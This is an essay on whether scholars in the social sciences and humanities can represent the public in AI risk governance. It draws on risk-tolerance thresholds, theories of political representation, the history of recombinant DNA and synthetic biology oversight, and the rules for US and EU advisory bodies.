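# Can Social Scientists and Humanities Scholars Represent Society in AI Risk Governance?

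## What would it take to represent society in decisions about AI risk?

AI risk governance is the process by which governments, international bodies and companies decide which risks from artificial intelligence to accept, reduce or forbid. The risks range from discrimination by automated systems to attacks on power grids, help with building biological weapons, and AI systems that escape human control. Much of the process consists of a few yes-or-no choices, such as whether a company may start training a larger model or release one it has finished. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that whoever makes such a choice accepts some level of risk, whether or not they write that level down.

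Companies now make most of these choices themselves. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can sign to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Under the code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them to its own model and decides whether to go ahead. It must describe whether and how outsiders influence that decision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the safety policies of twelve companies and found that no company stated its risk tolerance in terms of both probability and severity, or documented how it had arrived at a limit. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but left unclear what chance of such harm it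 would accept. Nearly all the companies scored zero for seeking outside or public input into their risk tolerance.

Officials write the rules and enforce them. Technical experts, mostly computer scientists and engineers, test models and estimate what could go wrong. Trade associations, unions and charities submit comments and send delegates. Scholars (academic researchers in the social sciences and humanities, including law, philosophy and ethics) sit on advisory boards and drafting groups. The public bears the risk but mostly learns about decisions afterwards. Whether one philosopher on a committee with nine engineers represents the public depends first on which part of the decision calls for a representative, and then on what representing the public takes.

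### One chance in 10,000

Suppose a company wants to release a new model, and the experts consulted by the national regulator estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the release would cause a catastrophe. Should the regulator allow it?

It is generous to assume that the experts agree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI researchers, cites one computer scientist, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and another, Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. The annual risk figure is also low compared with some published forecasts. If it stayed the same every year until 2100, the total risk would be less than 1%. According to the updated text of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance that AI will cause human extinction or near-extinction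 by then at about 3%.

Even if everyone accepts a 1 in 10,000 annual chance of catastrophe, the figure means little until someone defines a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as the death of more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. If a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth of eight billion people, each person's added risk of death would be 1/10,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The average toll would be 800 million × 1/10,000, or 80,000 deaths a year, although in almost every year no one would die from such a catastrophe.

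Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) once had to decide whether numbers like these were tolerable for nuclear power. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), HSE set 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that any member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant. It set a benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear stations, and about 1 in a million as the level below which spending more on safety would not be reasonable. The model passes when judged by the risk to each individual, which is exactly the benchmark for a new reactor.

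The verdict changes if we count the deaths together. In 1988 HSE also concluded that a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of a considerable accident, somewhere in a whole programme of reactors, would be just tolerable. The example uses the same figure, but the accidents HSE used for comparison would kill between 100 and 1,000 people. The Dutch nuclear limit, which Koessler and colleagues describe, tightens with the square of the death toll, so an accident that kills 10 × N people may have a yearly probability of at most 1/100,000 divided by N². For 1,000 deaths (N = 100) the limit is 1 in a billion. For 800 million deaths (N = 80 million) it is about 1.6 × 10⁻²¹, and the model's risk exceeds it by a factor of more than 10¹⁶. The formula was presumably never meant for tolls that large, so this factor shouldn't be taken literally. Still, a risk estimate that nobody disputes can meet one official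 limit and far exceed another.

### Estimating a risk and accepting it

The regulator cannot decide which of those limits to use by measurement alone. Experts can estimate how likely the catastrophe is, how many people it would kill, and what good the model might do in fields such as medicine. Someone must then judge how much of that risk is acceptable, for what gain, and who may be made to bear it. The distinction is old. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, held that the field mixes scientific questions with questions of public policy.

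According to Koessler and colleagues, a regulator has to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much the cost of precautions should count, and choose whether it would rather risk blocking a safe model or releasing a dangerous one when the estimates are uncertain. Calculation helps with all of this but does not remove the need for judgement. Maritime regulators, for instance, worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death by borrowing a ratio from aviation, with company revenue as the measure of benefit. Koessler and colleagues object that applying this method to AI could miss gains such as basic scientific advances, which may never show up in revenue. *The Economics of p(doom)* instead models what probability of catastrophe a "benevolent social planner" would tolerate in return for faster growth. That is reasonable in a model, but no such planner exists, so someone has to choose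 the planner's values.

The risks and benefits of a technology can also fall on different people. HSE gave the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby while people further away share the benefits. With the AI model, the company's owners and customers collect most of the early gains, but a farmer who has never used it carries the same added risk of 1 in 100,000 as they do, and so does everyone outside the country whose regulator is deciding.

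Estimating a risk is not entirely separate from judging whether it is acceptable. Someone who counts only deaths, or who sets the threshold for catastrophe at a tenth of humanity, has made a value judgment before estimating anything. Koessler and colleagues also warn that a company facing a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates. The public therefore has some stake in the estimates too. Still, people in quite different positions divide the two tasks in roughly the same way. Claudia Chwalisz of DemocracyNext, which campaigns for public deliberation, argues in *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* that experts can say what is possible, but the public is needed to say what is desirable. An Open University course teaches that scientists should measure risk and society as a whole should decide what is tolerable, with no group more entitled to decide than any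 other.

HSE was itself full of experts, but it wrote that final judgements about tolerable risk were "not matters for experts alone". The working group behind the document included an Oxford psychologist, Donald Broadbent, alongside engineers and officials, yet HSE still left it to Parliament and the public to weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators set the limits for AI because they think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies. They may well be right about that comparison, but it doesn't explain how a regulator would know what risk other people should live with, or what would entitle it to declare this.

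### Who "society" is

The public, affected people and stakeholders are often confused. The public is everyone who lives under the decision. Affected people are those who bear its consequences most heavily. *Regulating AI without the people*, an article on European policy, lists immigrants, Roma communities and rural residents with poor digital services as people who are often hit hardest by flawed automated decisions and have no part in making the policy. Stakeholders are organisations or groups with a recognised interest in the decision. A Roma family that loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm is affected but may have no organisation to speak for it, while an association of cloud-computing firms is a stakeholder even if it never suffers any harm. In the 1-in-10,000 case, the public and the affected are nearly the same group because the catastrophe could reach anyone, whereas a biased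 hiring tool mainly affects the applicants it treats unfairly.

Official language sometimes groups academics with representatives of civil society. The signatories of the European Commission's chapter recognise the importance of engaging "expert or lay representatives of civil society, academia, and other relevant stakeholders". A company could plausibly say it had acted in that spirit after talking to three professors and no one outside a university.

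Giving everyone access to AI does not give everyone a say in how it is governed. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguish wider use of AI from democratic control over it, and note that the two can conflict because a public with real control might choose to restrict access. Members of the public are also likely to disagree with one another. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), a survey of 1,000 people, 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. Anyone who presents "the public's view" of the release to the regulator has to explain how they accounted for that disagreement.

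### Four tests of a representative

Discussions of representation usually start with *The Concept of Representation* (1967), by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. For Pitkin, to represent absent people is to make them present again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the senses of the word that Pitkin distinguished, and four of them can serve as tests of whether someone represents society.

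*Authorisation* means that people give someone the right to speak or decide for them, through an act such as an election or appointment by a group. *Accountability* means that those people can demand reasons from their representative and can sanction or remove that person. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge has stressed that giving reasons and facing sanctions can occur separately. US Supreme Court judges, for example, publish their reasons, but voters cannot dismiss them. Both tests concern a person's formal position, so someone can pass them and still do the job badly.

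*Descriptive representation* means standing for a group by resembling it in traits or experience. *Substantive representation* means acting in the group's interests or in line with its considered views. Those interests and views can conflict when people want something that seems bad for them, and Pitkin did not fully resolve this tension. She thought representatives must use their own judgement but act in ways that the people they represent do not object to.

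A barrister from the capital who wins the parliamentary seat of a fishing port passes the first two tests, because the port's voters chose her and can vote her out, but she resembles hardly any of them. A fisherman from the port whom a minister picks for an advisory panel shares the town's life, but the town did not choose him and cannot remove him. Which of them does more for the fishing fleet is a separate question and can be judged only by their conduct.

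Pitkin's remaining sense, symbolic representation, depends on whether people accept someone as standing for them. Acceptance matters more in Michael Saward's work, where representation begins as a claim. Someone (the maker) tells an audience that a person or body (the subject) stands for a certain picture (the object) of a group of actual people (the referent). In the running example, a minister might present a philosopher on the regulator's advisory board to Parliament and the press as the voice of the nation's moral concerns. The philosopher is the subject, and "the nation's moral concerns" is the object, a picture of what millions of actual people (the referent) care about.

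Saward's approach extends representation well beyond elections, as Guasti and Geissel emphasise in *Saward's Concept of the Representative Claim Revisited* (2019). Both the audience for a representative claim and the people it describes may accept or reject it, which *Making representations*, a critical exchange about Saward's work, considers a persuasive feature of his approach. But a claim can go wrong because the two groups may not hear it at the same time. Parliament might accept a philosopher's claim to speak for the country, for example, while most of the country never learns of it. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* makes a related argument that when companies gather public input, inclusive and orderly deliberation is not enough unless people can also contest what a company declares to be in the public interest.

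### A strong claim and a weaker one

The objection to treating philosophers as representatives of the public has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that scholars can never represent the public. The weak version is that their discipline alone does not make them representatives, though they might become so in some other way.

Scholars can represent people if they are elected or appointed to do so. A law professor who wins a seat in parliament represents her constituents by the tests of authorisation and accountability, and a nurses' union can appoint a sociologist to speak for its members. In both cases the scholar's standing comes from the vote or the appointment, and a plumber could gain it in the same way.

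The weak form is consistent with these examples, and it is the one that matters in practice, because a committee that seats a philosopher and then assumes society has been heard is relying only on the philosopher's discipline. The weak form could still be wholly or partly false. If scholars closely resembled the population, they would partly meet the descriptive test. If training in sociology or ethics gave people reliable knowledge of what risks the public would accept and for what gain, a scholar could tell the regulator roughly what the public would say about the release, and that would count towards the substantive test. Authorisation and accountability would still have to come from elsewhere, because universities hire professors for their research and teaching, and the public has no part in the hiring.

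## How did social scientists come to be treated as the voice of society?

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Some feared that this technique, recombinant DNA, might accidentally produce a dangerous new microbe, and in 1974 a group of molecular biologists called for a worldwide pause in certain experiments. American scientists and officials then tried several ways of deciding how the work could resume, and the one that lasted gave scholars seats meant for the public.

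### Public seats on a scientific committee

In February 1975, 150 scientists met for three days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Journalists attended and a few lawyers spoke about liability, but no one came on behalf of the public. The organisers kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), the participants' published statement, describes their particular concern as whether to end the pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They voted to replace it with rules for containing the experiments. The scientists thought of the public as people whom an escaped microbe might infect. Senator Edward Kennedy complained later that year that they had made public policy in private.

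Cambridge, Massachusetts, by contrast, consulted its residents. When Harvard planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in 1976, the city council called a halt and the city manager appointed an eight-member Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise on what to do. Its members were all residents and included a nun who worked as a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor. The board spent several months questioning scientists on both sides, then recommended that the research go ahead with stricter safeguards than the federal ones. The council made the recommendations law in February 1977. One board member, Sheldon Krimsky, was a scholar of science policy at Tufts University, but he served as a resident like the others, and the council that acted on their advice answered to the city's voters.

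The federal safeguards came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American medical research. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing, which many scientists resented, before issuing them in June 1976. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson recalls Judge David Bazelon urging him to air everything because rules the public did not accept would be worthless. But the NIH committee that drafted the rules consisted mostly of scientists.

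In 1978 Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for health, ordered NIH to enlarge the committee and took over appointing its members. The Congressional Research Service (1982) counted 14 new members on 29 December 1978, six of whom were not biologists. Paul Berg, who had organised Asilomar, and several other scientists protested. According to the National Library of Medicine, they feared that laymen would not understand the science. Fredrickson described the aim as broadening the committee's "public (nonscientific) membership".

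If the public is everyone who is not a scientist, as the word in brackets suggests, then a law professor can fill a public seat as well as a bus driver can. The committee's later charter favours the professor, because it required at least four of up to 21 members to be knowledgeable in fields such as public health, the environment, ethics, law or "public attitudes" (NIH, 2011). A sociologist who studied what bus drivers thought would qualify, but the drivers themselves would qualify only if they also had expertise of this kind. This charter dates from more than thirty years after the expansion, so it can't show exactly how Califano defined the seats in 1978. He also chose at least one non-scientist with a different background, the former congressman Ray Thornton, who later chaired the committee. But Krimsky joined the national committee too, where a cabinet secretary had picked him and no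 city council took the final decision.

LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that people came to see the committee as "broadly representative of the spectrum of public opinion" after it expanded. That may accurately describe its reputation among the officials, scientists and legislators who followed its work, but most of the country had probably never heard of it.

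### A budget for ethics

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, gave scholars a much larger place in science, this time as researchers. James Watson, its first director, decided that it should also fund research on its ethical, legal and social implications, or ELSI. The project set aside 3–5% of its research funding for this work. *We have never been ELSI researchers* (Myskja, Nydal and Myhr, 2014) cites a total of $125 million over the 13 years.

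Watson had reasons to worry about the project's reception. A reference genome sets a norm and marks departures from it, which could remind people of eugenics. People might also learn from genetic tests that they would develop an untreatable disease, and insurers might find out too. Mikami (2025), in *From reading to writing genomes*, notes that Watson nevertheless started the programme without a clear idea of what it should study. It soon focused on four areas: privacy and fairness in the use of genetic information, the introduction of genetics into clinics, the conduct of research, and education. Some of this work seems to have mattered, since Mikami treats the 2008 American law against genetic discrimination as a leading example of what such discussions produced.

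The programme's stated goals were to understand the implications of the genome project, identify the main concerns and develop policy options, none of which required a scholar to speak for anyone. But the programme encouraged a division of labour in which biologists decided what to sequence and how, while lawyers, philosophers and social scientists dealt with the consequences. When a project has a separate budget and staff for "society", a biologist with a question about society is likely to take it to those staff. Funders in the United States and abroad then used the programme as a template, so the same division spread to other fields.

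Critics accused ELSI scholars of being too comfortable in this position. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called the programme a full employment act for his own profession. Langdon Winner, a political theorist, told Congress that researchers on the ethics of new technology drift towards easy questions and that bioethicists rarely say no. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett claimed that the genome project's funders had agreed to support ELSI research only if it dealt with the consequences of the science and left the scientific research itself alone.

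Myskja and colleagues, who defend the field, object that the critics offered little evidence. They concede that some projects probably did avoid trouble, but argue that a charge against ELSI research in general needs documentation of the research in general. They have a point, and Winner's remarks came from testimony, which is loose evidence. But they are defending the quality and independence of the research, and even excellent scholars with complete freedom to criticise the genome project would still have been there because a funder liked their proposals. Daniel Callahan, one of the founders of bioethics, described the field's position well when he said that bioethicists "became insiders by default", without ever settling whether they should be.

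### "Member of Society"

Social scientists' move from studying society to standing in for it is easiest to see in synthetic biology, which tries to design biological parts and organisms much as engineers design machines. British funders brought social scientists into the field early. In slides for the Foundation for Science and Technology (2009), the sociologist Nikolas Rose described their involvement as "obligatory" and linked it to a fear that public distrust would undermine the technology's opportunities. The same year, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, one of the two main British funders, listed public perceptions among the threats to the field and warned that they might obstruct research as they had with genetically modified (GM) crops.

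Andrew Balmer, Jane Calvert, Claire Marris and colleagues (2015) describe what it was like to be treated as the voice of society. Their paper, *Taking Roles in Interdisciplinary Collaborations*, draws on the experiences of social scientists who worked alongside synthetic biologists in Britain. At one meeting in 2007, the list of participants gave a social scientist's affiliation as "Member of Society". Everyone at the meeting was a member of society, but only the social scientist was listed that way, because the others had come as biologists or engineers.

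Balmer and colleagues call this role "representative of the public" and list it alongside others that scientists gave them, such as the foreteller, who is supposed to predict a technology's effects. Scientists expected the social scientist to report what the public thought and also to help win public acceptance. These two tasks do not fit together well, because a representative who has to win the public's acceptance is working for the scientists.

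The social scientists resisted this role partly because they had no mandate from the public. They also doubted that there was a single public with a settled view to report, since what people say about a technology depends partly on who asks, what they ask and which people they count. And if a committee treats one sociologist as the public, it has less reason to meet anyone else.

Calvert and Paul Martin had already questioned the arrangement in *The role of social scientists in synthetic biology* (2009). They distinguished contributors, who study a field's implications alongside the science, from collaborators, who help shape the research. Neither role involves representing the public. Marris (2015), in *The Construction of Imaginaries of the Public as a Threat*, cites them for the point that most social scientists on such committees would reject being described as representatives of the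 public. This included Marris herself, who had been invited onto such bodies. She reports that Britain's Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which advised on the field's development, had social scientists but excluded lay people and social movements from its inner circle.

According to Marris, scientists and officials at such meetings constantly talked about two absent groups, an uncommitted public that was ignorant and easily swayed, and the activists who would sway it. They expected better information to produce more favourable attitudes. A series of American opinion polls tested this by asking people about synthetic biology before and after giving them a short description of it. Fewer people had no opinion the second time, but the answers became slightly more negative overall. In the 2013 poll, 61% still wanted the research to move forward and 34% wanted a ban, so the respondents didn't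 fit the funders' picture of a frightened public either.

The three publications are limited evidence of how common the "Member of Society" treatment was. Balmer and colleagues pooled their own experiences rather than surveying the field, and Calvert, Martin and Marris all co-wrote that paper. The three works therefore come from overlapping members of one fairly small community, mostly in Britain, who were suspicious of the role before they wrote about it. A social scientist who enjoyed speaking for the public would have had little reason to join that group. The works do show that scientists and officials sometimes cast scholars in this role, and that those scholars thought it was a mistake. More recently, Mikami, who is outside that group, has argued that scholars should join such projects as "autonomous experts" with their own skills and values, rather than merely try to speak for society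 at large.

### When the public was in the room

At about the same time, British funders also tried asking the public directly. In 2009 the two research councils that funded much of the country's synthetic biology commissioned a public dialogue from a market research firm. *Synthetic biology dialogue follow up evaluation report* (Grant and Gardiner, 2011) describes twelve workshops in London, Llandudno, Newcastle and Edinburgh, with 160 members of the public attending three each. (Marris gives the number as 129.) Recruiters looked for a wide cross-section of people, and participants spent about 14 hours in discussion. Social scientists, like biologists, attended as specialists whom the participants could question. They didn't need to represent the public, because members of the public were there themselves.

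The participants were interested but wary. TNS-BMRB's report, *Synthetic Biology Dialogue*, found conditional support for the science, along with worries about misuse, the release of organisms into the environment, and large companies gaining monopolies through patents. It condensed their reactions into five questions for researchers: what the work was for, why scientists wanted to do it, what they stood to gain, what side effects it might have, and how anyone could be sure the scientists had got it right.

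Marris describes a standard list, in official reports on synthetic biology, of what experts assumed the public would worry about. Scientists drew it up with help from social scientists and ethicists, and it covered weapons, accidental harm, the creation of artificial life and sometimes patents. Workshop participants raised all of these, but they also asked who sets the direction of research and why, which the list largely left out. They wanted to hear about more than the consequences of research, which is where the ELSI division of labour had put society's concerns.

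A social scientist who knew earlier studies of public responses to new technologies might have predicted much of what the workshops produced. Marris says that the questions resembled the ones those studies had found. But a committee would have to tell this scholar apart from the ones who helped write the standard list, and it is hard to see how it could do that without asking the public.

After the workshops, someone still had to interpret what the public had said, and could misinterpret it. Organisers also had participants vote on whether various uses of synthetic biology were morally acceptable or useful, and showed the results on a screen. Marris thinks this encouraged scientists and officials to treat the workshops as an opinion poll. One funder announced in a press release that most people supported the research with conditions. Officials then took the conditions to mean tighter risk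 regulation and more attention to ethics, and overlooked the participants' concerns about accountability in research.

The dialogue had a modest effect on policy. Six to eight months after publication, Grant and Gardiner interviewed 16 people involved. One could not think of any policy that the dialogue had changed, and another said the dialogue had cost over £400,000. The research councils did take the public's concerns about regulation to the government's chief scientific adviser, and one of them began reviewing how it dealt with ethics in grant applications. One scientist found meeting the participants more useful than reading the report about them. A sociologist on the committee could not have replaced that meeting by summarising the report.

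### Whose values do ethicists use?

Social scientists in synthetic biology mostly tried to escape the role of public representative, but the American sociologist John Evans argues that bioethicists built a profession on a similar role. His book *Playing God?* (2002) traces several decades of debate over human genetic engineering. In the 1960s, theologians and scientists argued openly about the technology's aims and whether they were good. Scientists worried that such a debate could lead to laws restricting their work, and they preferred government advisory commissions.

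A commission of unelected experts has to explain why its values should guide public policy, and it can hardly appeal to its members' personal commitments, such as Catholicism or utilitarianism. Bioethicists answered with a few general principles, which the *Belmont Report* (1979), a government document on research with human subjects, lists as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Experts could apply these to almost any case and present them as values the public already held. Evans argues that this made bioethics attractive to officials, who could defend a decision by pointing to a method, but that it also narrowed the debate. People could ask whether an experiment had proper consent, but the scheme had no obvious place for questions about what sort of future the experiment served.

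In *The History and Future of Bioethics* (2012), Evans argues that if bioethicists who advise governments claim to apply the public's values, they should use social science to find out what those values are rather than assume them. Bioethicists would still work out what the values imply for particular policies.

Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who helped draft the *Belmont Report*, holds the opposing view in bioethics. In *A Defense of the Common Morality* (2003), a reply to other critics, he argues that some moral norms apply to everyone, whatever their culture or religion, because no society can achieve the basic aims of morality without them. Not killing innocent people and keeping promises are plausible examples. A bioethicist can appeal to such a norm without a public vote, just as anyone can point out that a policy would cheat people. A poll would not settle whether the norm is right,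 because a majority can be wrong.

This is a good defence of moral argument, but it gives much less support to speaking for the public, because Beauchamp also accepts that many moral questions lie outside the common core and that people can reasonably disagree about them. The AI release from the previous section surely raises one of these questions. "Do not cause needless harm" is about as widely shared as a principle can be, but it does not settle whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for better medicines. Two philosophers who both endorse the principle could give the regulator opposite advice, and neither could work out from the principle what the public would choose.

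### Four ethicists out of 52

When governments turned to AI, they set up similar bodies. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. Many members came from companies and universities, and a few from consumer groups, digital rights groups and trade unions. The Commission opened a draft of the guidelines to public comment before the group published the final version in April 2019.

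One member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, criticized the result the same month in a newspaper article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*. He counted four ethicists in the group and complained that industry dominated it. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Industry-friendly members wanted the phrase removed, and the final document used "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called for universities and civil society to take the debate back from industry.

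More ethicists might well have improved the guidelines without giving the public more of a voice. With twenty ethicists instead of four, the group would have had more people trained to notice when a firm prohibition had turned into a vague concern, and perhaps fewer with a financial interest in the change. If most Europeans opposed the scoring of citizens, the guidelines would also have come closer to their views. But the extra ethicists could not have known from their training what most Europeans thought, and some might have disagreed with Metzinger about where to draw the lines. The Commission would have chosen all twenty, and no citizen could have removed them. Metzinger's complaint was mainly about expertise and conflicts of interest, and it is strong on those terms. It is a complaint about representation only if ethicists are the public's delegates, which he did not need to claim.

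Some of the red lines returned in 2024, when the European Parliament and the governments of the member states adopted the AI Act. The Act bans many forms of social scoring but does not cover military uses of AI. Politicians whom voters could remove from office had given Metzinger part of what he had asked for.

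## In what capacity do scholars sit on AI advisory bodies?

A philosopher on a committee can give her own opinion or present someone else's. The social scientists who met synthetic biologists in Britain often had to work out for themselves which role others expected of them. In the United States, by contrast, a federal agency that sets up an advisory committee has to decide what kind of member each person is, because different ethics rules apply to each kind.

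### Independent judgement or a group's view

American advisory committees have two main kinds of outside member. A *special government employee* exercises independent judgement on the government's behalf. A *representative* speaks for an organisation or group with a stake in the committee's work, such as an industry, a union or an environmental group.

Special government employees must disclose their finances and are subject to conflict-of-interest laws. Representatives are exempt from the financial conflict-of-interest laws. The exemption makes some sense, because a delegate from the chip industry is supposed to be partial and everyone on the committee knows it. But a committee that relies on an economist's independent judgement needs to know whether she owns shares in a chip company.

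The two kinds of member would also behave differently in a meeting. Suppose the regulator from the earlier example asks a committee whether to allow a model with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. A philosopher who sits as a special government employee can change her mind during the meeting if someone makes a good argument, but a nurses' union delegate may have to check with the union before changing position.

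In *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies had mistakenly classed experts as representatives, although the experts spoke for no group. GAO asked the Office of Government Ethics to revise guidance from 1982 on who counts as a representative. The guidance referred to a "recognizable group of persons", which an official could take to cover all toxicologists or all ethicists.

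New guidance from the ethics office that July told agencies that a field of expertise is not a recognizable group in this sense, and that they should not make anyone a representative purely because of expertise. Under this guidance, a sociologist does not represent sociologists, let alone the public.

The ethics office seems to have been more concerned with members' finances than with democracy. It acknowledged that some agencies might be calling members representatives mainly to spare them from disclosing their finances, and it told agencies to correct any such labels immediately. The rule therefore doesn't settle who can represent whom in general, and a sociologist might still know a great deal about what the public wants. But it does require officials to be specific. After GAO's report, the General Services Administration, which oversees the committee system, added a compulsory field to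 its database for the group that each representative represents. An official who wanted to seat a bioethicist on behalf of society would have to fill in that field, but society is not an organisation that could have sent her.

In 2005 the ethics office warned that officials often took committee members to be representatives merely because the law that created the committee used the word "represent". A law that calls for a committee to represent several fields may require only a mix of expertise.

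GAO also asked that each committee's reports explain whether they contained independent advice or a consensus among interested groups. The General Services Administration supported the idea, but in 2008 it was still reluctant to require this without clear legal authority. A minister or journalist who reads only the final report may therefore not know whether its conclusions were reached by people free to follow the evidence or negotiated by delegates.

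### Should committees judge experts only by their expertise?

In *Fairly Balanced*, the political theorist Mark Brown (2008) thinks officials distinguish experts from representatives in the wrong way. Brown starts from the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view and functions. By 2006 there were 916 committees with 67,346 members, but Congress had never made clear what a balanced committee represents.

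A 1971 Senate bill would have reserved at least a third of advisory committee seats for people "knowledgeable and competent to represent the interests of the public". This comes close to the idea that a scholar can represent society, since it would have made knowledge a qualification for representing the public. Another version would have required committees to be representative of people with a "direct interest" in their work. Congress chose the vaguer wording about balance. However, the Senate's report on the final bill summarised this requirement as a matter of direct interests, and federal courts have repeatedly relied on that summary.

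According to Brown, agencies apply a double standard, assessing experts by their professional competence and representatives by their political interests. When an economist advises on AI and jobs, for example, the agency considers only whether she is a good economist, even though she may have strong views about how much unemployment is worth accepting for faster growth. It considers only what a union delegate wants, even though the delegate may know better than the economist how a warehouse uses its scheduling software.

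Brown was writing after reports that George W. Bush's administration had vetted nominees to advisory committees to make sure they supported the president. He calls the effects of its interference with science advice disastrous. But he also criticises opponents who demanded advice free of politics, because controversies such as sex education and global warming involve conflicts over values as well as facts. If everyone has to pretend that experts have no politics, people who disagree about values end up arguing about whose science is sound.

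Instead, Brown would balance committees by *perspective*, meaning the questions and concerns people bring to a discussion because of what they have lived through or studied. People can gain a social perspective from unemployment, racial discrimination or pregnancy, and a professional one from training in microbiology, theology or anthropology. Unlike an interest, a perspective does not commit anyone to a particular outcome. Someone who has been unemployed might ask how a rejected applicant can appeal against a hiring algorithm, then listen to the answer and decide that the system is fine.

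This gives scholars a more honest reason to sit on a committee, since an anthropologist would contribute anthropology without having to claim to represent society. Brown also points out that experts are effectively laypeople outside their own specialities. A philosopher discussing network security is in much the same position as a bus driver, so Brown sees little reason to separate lay and expert members.

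The proposal does not make scholars representatives of the public. Brown accepts that experts may share a social perspective because they belong to the professional class. A committee that covered ten academic disciplines but included no one who had depended on a welfare office would therefore be unbalanced by Brown's standard. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a committee needs, since there are far more perspectives than seats.

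Brown is describing bodies that advise, and he argues that their purpose is to improve the reasoning behind decisions. In his view, votes in a democracy should count equally, but opinions in a deliberation need not. This argument works well when a committee is discussing which harms from the AI model the regulator has overlooked. It works less well when the choice is whether to accept the remaining risk, because having the best argument does not entitle someone to accept a risk on behalf of millions of other people. Brown would probably agree, since he notes that the great majority of federal advisory committees have no formal power to make binding decisions.

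### The EU's two advisory bodies

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts (Article 68) and a separate advisory forum of stakeholders (Article 67). The Commission appointed the members of both for two-year terms on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

The panel has 60 members. It warns the European Commission's AI Office about systemic risks and advises on how to classify and evaluate general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The announcement lists the members' experience as frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact, although the Commission calls them all "leading technical experts" on another page. Ten come from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers (ELLIS, 2026). Another five are current or former members of a University of Cambridge research centre on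 the future of intelligence.

A scholar of societal impact sits on this panel on the same terms as an engineer. In its call for applicants, the European Commission (2025) said it would appoint individuals "in a personal capacity", meaning that they use their own judgement and have no duty to state anyone else's view. Members cannot pass their responsibilities to a colleague. They must publish a declaration of their interests and, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains, they may neither seek nor take instructions from anyone.

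A panel member who promised to say whatever a citizens' group told her would break that last rule. But someone who is free from instructions can still be a representative. Germany's constitution describes members of the Bundestag as representatives of the whole people and, in the same sentence, frees them from orders and instructions. The difference is that German voters elect the Bundestag and can vote its members out, while the Commission chooses the scientific panel and decides whether a member still meets the conditions for serving.

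The forum is larger and more varied. The European Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants across civil society, academia and industry, including small companies. The forum also has five permanent members, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* lists as the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and three standards organisations.

The EU AI Act Advisory Forum is meant to have a balanced selection of stakeholders. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, which works on civil society's legal rights, found that 36 of the 174 members, or about a fifth, represent organisations registered as non-profit. This may overstate the share of groups that campaign for the public, since a trade association can also be a non-profit. The Commission also finished choosing members nine months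 after applications closed, so the forum missed the drafting of guidelines on prohibited and high-risk AI in the first half of 2026.

Professors can sit on either body. They give their own judgement on the panel, while on the forum academia is one of several groups with interests of their own. For instance, the AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, and universities have a stake in how broadly officials read that exemption. An academic seat also does not have to go to a social scientist or philosopher. According to Politecnico di Milano's *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), one forum member is a professor in that university's department of electronics, information and bioengineering.

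A sociologist in Gatti's seat might know much more about how Europeans live with automated decisions, but she would serve in the same capacity and would not represent the European public either.

### Forty experts from five regions

The United Nations also keeps scientific assessment apart from political discussion. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and presents an annual report to a separate meeting of governments and stakeholders. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* about the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any conflicts of interest.

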